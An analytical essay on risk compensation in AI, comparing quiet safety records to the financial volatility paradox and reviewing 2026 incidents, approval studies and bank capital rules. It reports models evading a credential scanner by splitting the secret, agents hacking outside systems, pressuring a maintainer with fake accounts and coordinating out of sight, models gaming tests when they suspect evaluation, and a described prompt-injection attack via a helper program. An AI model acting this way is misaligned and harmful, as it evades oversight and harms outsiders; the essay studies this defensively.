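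Correlated failures can make AI's safety record look better than the risk warrants. Suppose 1,000 firms use separate AI systems, each with a 1% chance of a severe failure in a given year. About ten firms have one each year, so the danger is visible. If all 1,000 instead use the same model, with a 1% chance each year of a flaw that causes a severe failure at every firm at once, the expected number of failures is still ten a year, but there is an 82% chance of going 20 years without any. *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (2026) warns that reliance on the same models and datasets could let local failures cascade.

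A shared flaw could also produce something like forced sales. If ten firms each need 40 temporary workers to replace the same faulty AI system, and the local agencies have 100, two firms can withdraw the system without much trouble. If all ten withdraw it at once, they need 400 workers, and most of the work stops. Each firm's fallback plan may have looked adequate when its managers considered only their own firm's needs.

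*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI systems as a source of endogenous risk. Its AI agents divert some of their capacity from useful work to a proxy task that earns them more reward. When firms install more AI, agents divert some of the new capacity too, which raises the chance of a loss that hits everyone. The higher risk makes useful work less rewarding, so agents divert more. But useful work also becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, and the proxy task becomes less rewarding as more agents turn to it, which limits the feedback. If the feedback is strong enough, adding AI capacity can reduce total output.

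### An invented example

Suppose a firm's AI system becomes much more reliable, and the firm responds by giving it more work and wider permissions. All the figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 1 | 0.2 |
| Failures a year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average damage per failure | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected damage a year | $1 million | $4 million |

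If failures per task fall by 80% while the number of tasks rises tenfold and the average damage per failure doubles, total expected damage is 0.2 × 10 × 2 = 4 times as high, even though each task is safer.

If the good record caused all of the expansion, the offset is 475%. Expected damage would have fallen by $0.8 million with no change in exposure, and the firm's response added $3.8 million. But the firm might have expanded anyway, because the system had become cheaper or more capable. If tasks would have grown fivefold even with the old failure rate, expected damage would have been $5 million without the safety gain, and $1 million with the gain and no further response. Actual expected damage was $4 million, so the response cancelled $3 million of a $4 million gain, an offset of 75%. The table therefore fits either a partial offset or one far above 100%, depending on why the firm expanded.

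The expansion may also be a good decision. If each task is worth $5 to the firm, its yearly gain after damage rises from $4 million to $46 million. But if the wider permissions also make possible a new kind of failure that costs $500 million, and one failure in 10,000 is of this kind, then 2,000 failures a year add $100 million to the expected yearly damage. The gain becomes an expected loss of $54 million, though the firm would still have an 82% chance of avoiding such a failure in any given year.

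### Where the analogy fails

No formula ties an AI system's permissions to its past failures the way a value-at-risk limit ties a bank's leverage to volatility. Managers decide how much to trust the system, and their decisions also depend on cost, competition and what the system can do. They are more like Minsky's loan officers, who gradually revised their conventions, than like banks following a risk limit. Exposure may therefore grow less predictably than leverage does, and firms have less reason to cut back at the same time after a failure. Without a formula, nothing forces a firm to cut back when failures increase.

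AI also has no market price whose fall triggers further sales. When one hospital stops using a model, the model still works just as well everywhere else. Users who drop a model may compete for scarce replacements, but this affects other users much less than a falling price affects other investors, so an AI failure may be less likely to become self-reinforcing.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring the companies that develop the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers would insist on minimum safeguards. The premiums could act as a price for AI risk and so give warning of it, but that price could be badly wrong, as the price of insurance against bank defaults was before 2008.

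Each new model also changes the underlying hazard. A bank's volatility estimate goes out of date when the market changes, whereas AI developers deliberately replace the model they have been measuring. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they hit the limits of their sandbox, but the new one kept trying to get around them. Years of good behaviour by the earlier models would have been little help in predicting this failure.

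Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the danger of using a model of a given capability, which builds up month by month, from the "step hazard" of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. In Gan's main example, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate from data. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. On these figures, developers have a 71% chance of getting through the first 15 months safely. If they do, they face a 65% chance of catastrophe in the next three.

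Finally, an AI model may behave differently when it suspects a test, which a share price can't do. Suppose a model fails in 1 task out of 1,000 when it suspects a test and in 10 out of 1,000 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks, testers will measure about 1.9 failures per 1,000 tasks, while users will see 9.1. More tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the wrong number. Financial risk measures can also be distorted, but by people rather than by the asset itself. Bank traders, for example, can game a measure by choosing positions that rarely lose money but lose a great deal when they do.

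### When developers spend safety on performance

The analogy so far concerns people who use AI. Developers can also respond to greater safety by building more powerful systems. Economists call this risk compensation, and several have modelled it for AI.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the safety–performance tradeoff model, which Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues developed. In the model, companies compete to build the best AI system, and a system with higher performance is more likely to cause a disaster. A safety discovery makes any given system safer, but it also lets a company build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. Since its rivals can do the same, each company has a reason to use some of the safety gain to increase performance. Competition can lead companies to use the whole gain this way, leaving AI as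 dangerous as before the discovery.

Total risk can even rise, but only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation describes these conditions as restrictive and the result as "highly unlikely to apply in practice". So the model gives much stronger support for a partial or full offset of the safety gain than for the claim that safety research makes AI more dangerous.

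If companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, they can't offset a safety gain by pushing it further. Small safety discoveries may therefore help more when companies are reckless than when they are holding back because of the danger. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety discovery leads to new techniques that also raise the limit on performance.

*Notes on risk compensation* reaches a more pessimistic result with a single developer and no competition. The developer chooses how much capability, *C*, to build, given the amount of safety work, *S*, others have done. The chance of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*), which falls as capability increases, but more slowly with more safety work. The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without AI. It maximizes (*C* + *k*)e^(−*C*/*S*), which gives *C* = *S* −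 *k*, or *C* = 0 if *S* is less than *k*. The table uses *k* = 1.

| Safety work | Capability, no upper limit | Chance of survival | Capability, upper limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Without an upper limit, more safety work always makes a catastrophe more likely once the developer starts building, so the offset exceeds 100%. The developer isn't making a mistake, because the extra capability makes up for the danger. If it thought life without AI was no better than a catastrophe (*k* = 0), the chance of survival would stay at 37% however much safety work others did, which would be an offset of exactly 100%.

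The result depends heavily on the assumption that more capability is always worth having. *Notes on risk compensation* illustrates this with aircraft. When planes were extremely dangerous, hardly anyone flew, so early safety improvements probably led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from a plane that flies more recklessly. The right-hand side of the table has the same pattern. It is unclear whether AI is near the point where more capability adds little, but that seems unlikely while developers are still competing to build more capable models.

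Underestimating the danger increases the risk further. Suppose *S* is 4 but the developer thinks it is 8. It builds capability of 7, instead of the 3 it would build if it knew the true value. It expects a 42% chance of survival, but the true chance is 17%.

How developers use a safety gain also depends on the kind of gain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each advance at any speed from 0 to 1 while a safety threshold rises at a steady speed, *g*. The threshold is the highest capability that people know how to handle without risk. If the leading firm goes beyond it, there is a chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

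In the simplest version, the hazard is the same at any distance beyond the threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that start together at the threshold can stay there. Between those values, either outcome is possible.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is 1.2 a year, the firms keep to the threshold and there is no risk. If it falls to 0.4, they race, and the chance of disaster in the first year is 33%. This is an extreme version of the volatility paradox, in which making disasters less likely at any given capability makes them more likely overall.

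Now suppose the hazard is 0.4 and safety research makes the threshold rise at a speed of 0.9. The cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms keep to the threshold again, because racing no longer gets them much further ahead than waiting does. Safety research can therefore help by letting firms safely build more, or hurt by making reckless development less deadly. Real research probably does some of both, and real firms are never as sure where the threshold is as the model assumes.

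*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), finds a similar ambiguity when computing power becomes cheaper. Developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and cheaper computing makes AI safer or more dangerous depending on which benefits more. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), considers governments instead of companies and concludes that risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefits of safer technology.

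None of these models measures what real developers do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers people prefer, is a plausible example. It makes AI more reliable, and *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that it may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models. Competition gives them another reason to release such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival, much as Wojnilower's bankers feared losing business if they lagged behind.

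### The case for gradual deployment

Many developers would say that AI becomes safe through greater use after a good record, an approach they call iterative deployment. A developer releases a system to a limited group, watches what goes wrong, fixes it and then widens access. OpenAI defends this approach in detail in its account of its long-running model, where it writes, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

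The existing tests had missed the model's attempts to get around restrictions. In one case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model, so the model split the credential in two and reassembled it later. Each step could look harmless on its own. After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity. OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get around the new safeguards when it published its account, several weeks after restoring limited access.

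This differs from the volatility paradox, in which lenders become more confident because nothing has gone wrong for a long time. OpenAI restored access because it had made specific changes in response to a failure. Finding and fixing failures justifies wider use much better than seeing no failures, which may only mean that nobody has tried anything difficult. A company that never let anyone use its models would learn less about them, and might face its first real failure with a much more powerful system.

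The argument works best if each system resembles the last. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi quotes an earlier OpenAI statement of this assumption. OpenAI had once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and it withheld its GPT-2 model out of caution. It later came to see progress as continuous and concluded that the way to make the next system safe was to "learn from the current system". But its long-running model failed in ways that earlier ones hadn't, so lessons from one model may not fully apply to the next.

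It also matters that the failures stay small. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended iterative deployment after the company's agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing the New York Times, reported in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) that he called the break-ins lessons and said facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. OpenAI did learn something from these failures, but some of the harm fell on outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Altman had made a separate argument in October, reported by Revell (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. On that argument, wider use can be worthwhile if the benefits are large enough, even if nobody learns anything from the failures.

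How quickly developers widen access affects how much they can learn before the stakes rise. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger of any later AI model to about 36% of what it would have been. Three competing developers get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while a common limit on the computing power they use to make AI more capable would extend it to 69 months. By the end of the period, safety research has cut the danger of a given AI model to about 21% of its original level in the first case and 0.3% in the second. If the race continues, giving safety research a quarter of all computing power, five times its usual share, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the common limit.

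Gan's figures depend on safety knowledge growing at a steady rate, however widely people use AI. If much of that knowledge comes from use, as OpenAI argues, holding models back would also slow the learning, and a long delay would help less than the figures suggest. But a developer can let people use an existing model for longer before training a stronger one.

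## Has a run of minor AI failures led people to take larger risks?

People give AI systems more freedom as they get used to them. This is an example of the volatility paradox only if the systems have had few serious failures and people give them more freedom for that reason.

### How quiet is the record?

Some measured failure rates have fallen substantially. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported fewer escapes from test sandboxes (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). Earlier versions had already improved in a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

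The lower rates may be partly due to models suspecting that they were being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. That doesn't mean it acted on this every time. Anthropic's own audit linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gave little indication of how those choices differed.

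A test can exaggerate an improvement in a model's behaviour if the model recognizes that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a task that invites cheating to Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. So from one version to the next, cheating fell by about two fifths without the sentence and by almost nine tenths with it. This was a small test, with one task and a couple of days' work.

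The record of real incidents got much worse in July 2026. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm but still called it serious.

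In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents working in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorized message board, and that agents coordinated the hack there over several days.

Anthropic also searched its own records, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking exercises. In August it found a fourth, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that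 the model used to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious.

So in June 2026 the safety record looked better than it was, because Anthropic didn't notice the January incident until seven months after it happened.

Simple counts of incidents don't help much. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organization METR, had listed 44 cases by June in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and concealed something. Nobody knows how many tasks produced those 44 cases, so we can't turn the count into a failure rate. The count also depends heavily on who reports. Anthropic's published safety reports supplied 21 of the cases, so without them the catalogue would have been about half as long and Anthropic's models would have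 looked safer. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

The record is calmest for ordinary users. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, most carried little risk and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The record is no longer calm for developers and testers who run the strongest models with safeguards off, or for outsiders whose systems those models attacked. No AI agent has caused a catastrophe, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised the company's assessment of that risk from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents.

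### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic has published two studies of how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user switched these requests off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users.

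The longest turns also got longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole explanation, because the increase was smooth across model releases. The increase partly reversed after mid-January, when many new users arrived.

These figures don't follow the same people over time. Someone who tries the agent, loses a day's work and gives up never reaches 750 sessions, so the experienced users are skewed toward people who had good luck or liked autonomy from the start.

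The second study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), compared how well people and a second AI model stopped dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did not run that command. Anthropic then tested the second model on the same commands.

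| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. Of the 116 commands the check allowed, the testers caught only 6, so having a tester review what it allowed would have raised the total only to 89.6%. The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

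They weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. But real users aren't very careful either. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips approvals. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

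### Trust, fatigue or convenience?

Fatigue explains the drop within a session most naturally. Users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent puts forward before starting work. People who had simply stopped caring what the agent did would presumably wave the plans through too. (A high approval rate alone proves little, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless. The planted commands are better evidence.)

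But the drop could also involve learning. Each harmless request adds to the tester's work and is also evidence that the agent is safe, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A tester who began by treating every possible rate of dangerous commands as equally likely would, after 50 harmless ones, put the chance that the next was dangerous at 1 in 52, or about 2%. That low estimate is a reason to read less closely when time is short, but not a good reason to approve a command that looks dangerous on the screen.

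The rise in auto-approval over hundreds of sessions may also reflect the time users took to find the setting. The agent asked for approval by default, so users who preferred speed could have switched once they found the option, without changing their view of the risk.

Improvements in the agent may have justified some of the extra trust. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users.

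Anthropic interprets the change as a shift to a better kind of supervision, arguing that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight" because they watch the agent work and step in when needed. The rise in interruptions is consistent with this, but stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons that Anthropic lists for them. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had got enough help, wanted to take over or had changed their minds. Experienced users may also interrupt more simply because they set harder tasks.

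People also seem to supervise agents less as tasks get more complex. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This is only weak evidence of complacency, because approving each step is less practical when there are hundreds, and complex tasks aren't always dangerous.

Fatigue and convenience are enough to explain most of these figures. A clean record may well have contributed, especially to the slow rise in auto-approval, but neither study measured what users believed about the risk.

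### More exposure doesn't always mean more risk

Total risk can fall even when users hand over more work to AI, if they also get a better safety check. Anthropic reports that among business customers, people using the automated check completed about 25% more proposed code changes. If the number of dangerous commands grows in proportion to the work, and each does the same damage, total damage would also rise by about 25% unless the check stopped a larger share of those commands.

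| Who reviews | Dangerous commands | Get through | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 1,000 | 864 | |
| Automated check, same work | 1,000 | 110 | 0% |
| Automated check, 25% more work | 1,250 | 138 | 4% |
| Automated check, 7.8 times the work | 7,845 | 864 | 100% |

Handing over 25% more work cancels only about 4% of the gain in safety. To cancel all of it, users would have to hand over nearly eight times as much work, or let each mistake do nearly eight times as much damage.

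Greater exposure alone therefore doesn't show that total risk has risen. But a factor of eight isn't a very large margin if people also give the agent access to more valuable things. An agent that moves from a test project to a live payment system could easily do more than eight times as much damage with one bad command.

The advantage also depends on how careless the users were. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check missed about 9 of 52 dangerous actions agents attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A user who reads every command closely and catches nine in ten dangerous ones would probably be worse off switching to the check. Anthropic concedes that for such people the switch is "arguably a regression", and recommends that users still review high-stakes changes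 themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These are shares of flagged sessions only, so they don't establish which mode had less harm across all sessions. For example, if Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, the overall rates would be 0.063% and 0.072%, slightly higher with the automated check. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

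### The argument about normalized deviance

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that the AI industry is repeating the mistakes behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He takes his central idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who described how an organization breaks one of its own safety rules, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes normal practice.

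Before the Challenger disaster in January 1986, engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, especially in cold weather. Managers came to accept the damage because all 24 earlier flights had succeeded. Even if nobody had ever seen a damaged seal, 24 successes would not have ruled out a loss rate of 12% per flight, by the formula for clean records given earlier.

Rehberger thinks something similar happens when companies let language models take important actions even though they know the models are unreliable. Mostly it goes well, and teams then take another shortcut or drop human review because "it worked last time". His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Companies keep releasing agents with a warning attached, even though researchers have repeatedly demonstrated such attacks. Since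 many products use the same few models, one attack could work against a lot of them.

This differs from the volatility paradox in that the shuttle's managers had repeated warnings and came to treat them as normal, whereas Minsky's loan officers became less careful because their borrowers kept repaying. If Rehberger is right, a run of minor failures can also encourage risk-taking, because each one shows people that they can live with the problem.

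The programmer and writer Simon Willison agreed with Rehberger. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it did real economic harm, and predicted that 2026 would bring a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents.

Anthropic's August article amounts to a reply to Rehberger, though it doesn't mention him. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with the automated check on. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But we learn much less from ten attempts at one scenario than from ten different scenarios, and if we count only the 72 scenarios, the limit is about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas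 real attackers would adapt theirs to the current one.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that an automated check is safer than asking people to approve everything, but he wanted more independent confirmation and noted that the check still let through 11% of the planted commands. He also described an attack that he thought no such check could stop. In this attack, a software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper program steals the user's data. Running the helper program would look like an ordinary step in the work.

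A more general objection to Rehberger's argument is that dropping a safety rule isn't reckless if the rule hardly works, and approvals catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic also tested a replacement before it changed the default, whereas the shuttle's managers relied on past success. Rehberger's argument applies much better to users who skip approvals altogether, since they gave up a weak check without replacing it.

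His essay gives good examples of companies releasing products with known weaknesses, but it doesn't establish why they do it. He also mentions competition and cost savings, which could lead a company to take the same shortcuts even if it had never gone a year without a serious failure.

### What changed after the incidents of 2026?

Developers and testers tightened their limits quickly. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, according to its first account of the incidents. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, and that OpenAI paused some of its own for two weeks. According to a congressional letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI also isolated the model at the centre of its incident and postponed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

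Pausing was a change of position for Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had previously argued that its models' growing capabilities would not create an immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. It used the pauses to strengthen its sandboxes and introduce real-time monitoring. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

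AISI also paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by October 1 it had restricted the agents' internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, and that it was resuming most of the work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that outside companies testing Anthropic's models must now use hardened sandboxes with no internet access and check whether a task is possible before setting it. The last rule matters because an agent with an impossible task has more reason to look for a way around the limits.

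The pauses lasted from a couple of weeks to about two months. Those who resumed had new safeguards in place, so they didn't return to their old level of exposure once the news died down.

Meanwhile, ordinary users got agents that asked for their approval less often. On August 7, three days after AISI published its first report on Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that the automated check would replace step-by-step approval as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In October it said it would extend this to most Claude apps. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, uses a similar check, which blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. Cursor interrupts the user in only about 7% of conversations that use the check.

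Whether the automated check counts as loosening depends on what the user did before. A user who skipped all approvals now has a safeguard; one who clicked "approve" without reading has a better safeguard than before; and one who read every command has probably lost a little safety. Anthropic later tested the check on its three main incidents and found that it would have blocked two.

We don't know whether users became more careful, because Anthropic's figures on their settings end in June, before the disclosures. Most users had suffered no harm from the July incidents, which happened in tests with the usual safeguards off, so they might reasonably have thought the news had little to do with them.

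The companies' reaction shows that failures affect exposure. A developer that pauses after a bad month might also push ahead after a run of good ones. But that effect may be weaker, because a serious incident also brings lawsuits, political pressure and specific faults to fix.

### How to isolate the effect of a clean record

To test whether a clean record makes people take more risk, researchers would have to vary only the record. They could give two groups of programmers the same agent and the same tasks in a closed test environment, and make the agent commit a visible but minor error in 10% of tasks for one group and 2% for the other. After 50 tasks, a typical programmer would have seen five errors in the first group and one in the second.

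Each programmer would then choose how much of a cash bonus to stake on the agent's unreviewed work, knowing that a severe failure would wipe out the stake. Both groups would see the same number of approval requests and save the same amount of time by skipping review, so neither fatigue nor convenience could explain a difference between them.

Suppose that the first group stakes $100 on average and the second $150, and that the chance of a severe failure is 2% for the first group. The effect of the extra $50 depends on whether the second group's cleaner record reflects real safety. If the chance of a severe failure has fallen in proportion to the rate of minor errors, to 0.4%, the expected loss drops from $2.00 to $0.60. It would have dropped to $0.40 without the larger stake, so the larger stake cancels 12.5% of the reduction. If the chance of a severe failure is still 2%, the expected loss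 rises to $3.00. The programmers have seen only minor errors and can't tell these cases apart, so one experiment covers both.

The experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in auto-approval from 20% to 25%. Each group would be slightly larger than the whole sample in Anthropic's August study.

A simpler version of that study could separate fatigue from learning. Partway through, the researchers would tell some testers that they had just approved a dangerous command, then plant another one later. If those testers became much more alert than the others after the same number of requests, their earlier carelessness probably came from believing the agent was safe. If they soon went back to approving everything, fatigue would be the better explanation.

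Companies could also study this using records they already have. If an agent makes a noticeable mistake in 2% of tasks, about 36% of users will see none in their first 50 tasks, just by luck. A company could compare how much freedom these users later gave the agent with how much other users gave it. It would have to compare people doing similar work with the same version of the agent, because those who set harder tasks see more mistakes and may also differ in how cautious they are.

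None of this would be much use for studying the highest-stakes decisions, such as when to train or release a stronger model. Only a handful of companies make these decisions, and a failure at one affects what the others do, so any comparison group would have seen the same record.

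## What can be watched or limited when a quiet record misleads?

Regulators can't run controlled experiments on banking crises. Since 2008 they have relied more on rules that should help even if nobody knows how strongly calm periods encourage risk-taking. Some limit exposure directly, and others measure risk in ways that a few quiet years can't change much.

### Caps and long memories

Most bank capital rules depend on measured risk. A bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, which is low for a safe mortgage and high for a risky business loan, and must hold capital equal to a set percentage of the total. A leverage cap limits a bank's total assets relative to its capital, without risk weights.

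Suppose a bank must have capital equal to 13% of its risk-weighted assets and at least 3.25% of all its assets. The Bank of England considers 13% about right for British banks on average, and 3.25% is the basic British leverage requirement.

| Average risk weight | Leverage allowed by the 13% rule | Leverage allowed by both rules |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 25% | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| 20% | 38.5 | 30.8 |

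The bank can double its leverage as the average weight falls from 50% to 25%, but the cap prevents any further increase if the weight falls below 25%.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) reports that average risk weights in Britain have fallen. There is some evidence that banks' assets became safer, but complex and opaque lending also grew, and its weights are more likely to be wrong. The cap is useful because it works whether the assets are safer or the weights are wrong.

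The leverage cap's drawback is that it treats a government bond like a risky loan, so a bank at the cap can earn more by swapping safe assets for risky ones. Partly for this reason, American regulators loosened the cap for the largest banks from April 2026 (the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025)). They want it to be a backstop rather than a "frequently binding constraint", in the words of the final rule published by the OCC, which regulates national banks. The Bank of England has proposed changes that would lower the leverage requirement for large British banks by about 0.2 percentage points.

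Another approach keeps the risk estimate but makes it slower to fall. Suppose monthly volatility was 4% in one turbulent year and 2% in each of the nine years since. A bank that looks only at the last year estimates 2%, and a 1% value-at-risk limit allows it leverage of 21.5. Using all ten years gives an estimate of 2.3% and leverage of 18.8, so a longer history helps little if most of it was calm. If the bank has to use the worst year on record, its leverage stays at 10.7 however long the calm lasts. International rules agreed in 2009 moved partway towards this by making banks add a second value-at-risk figure, calculated from a year of severe losses.

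### Buffers for bad times

A cap can't stop forced sales, because a bank at its cap has to shrink after any loss. The countercyclical capital buffer is meant to help with this. Regulators make banks build up extra capital in good times and let them use it in bad ones.

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 and must hold capital of 10%, plus a buffer of 2%. It then loses 2, which leaves assets of 98 and capital of 10. If the 12% requirement still applies, the bank can support assets of only 83 and has to shed about 15. If the regulator releases the buffer, capital of 10 can support assets of 100, and the bank doesn't have to shed anything. (Banks may legally dip into a buffer without a release, but they avoid it, because doing so restricts their dividends and worries investors.)

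When the pandemic began, most countries had no capital buffer to release. Miettinen and Nier (2025), in *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, count about 85 jurisdictions with rules for one, but only 17 had set it above zero. Many regulators had been waiting for a signal from the credit gap, which is the ratio of private credit to national output minus its long-run trend. After a big boom, the trend can stay high for years. If credit rises from 100% of output to 180% and then falls to 150%, the trend might be 170%. The gap is then −20 points and signals no danger, although debt relative to output is still 50% higher than before the boom.

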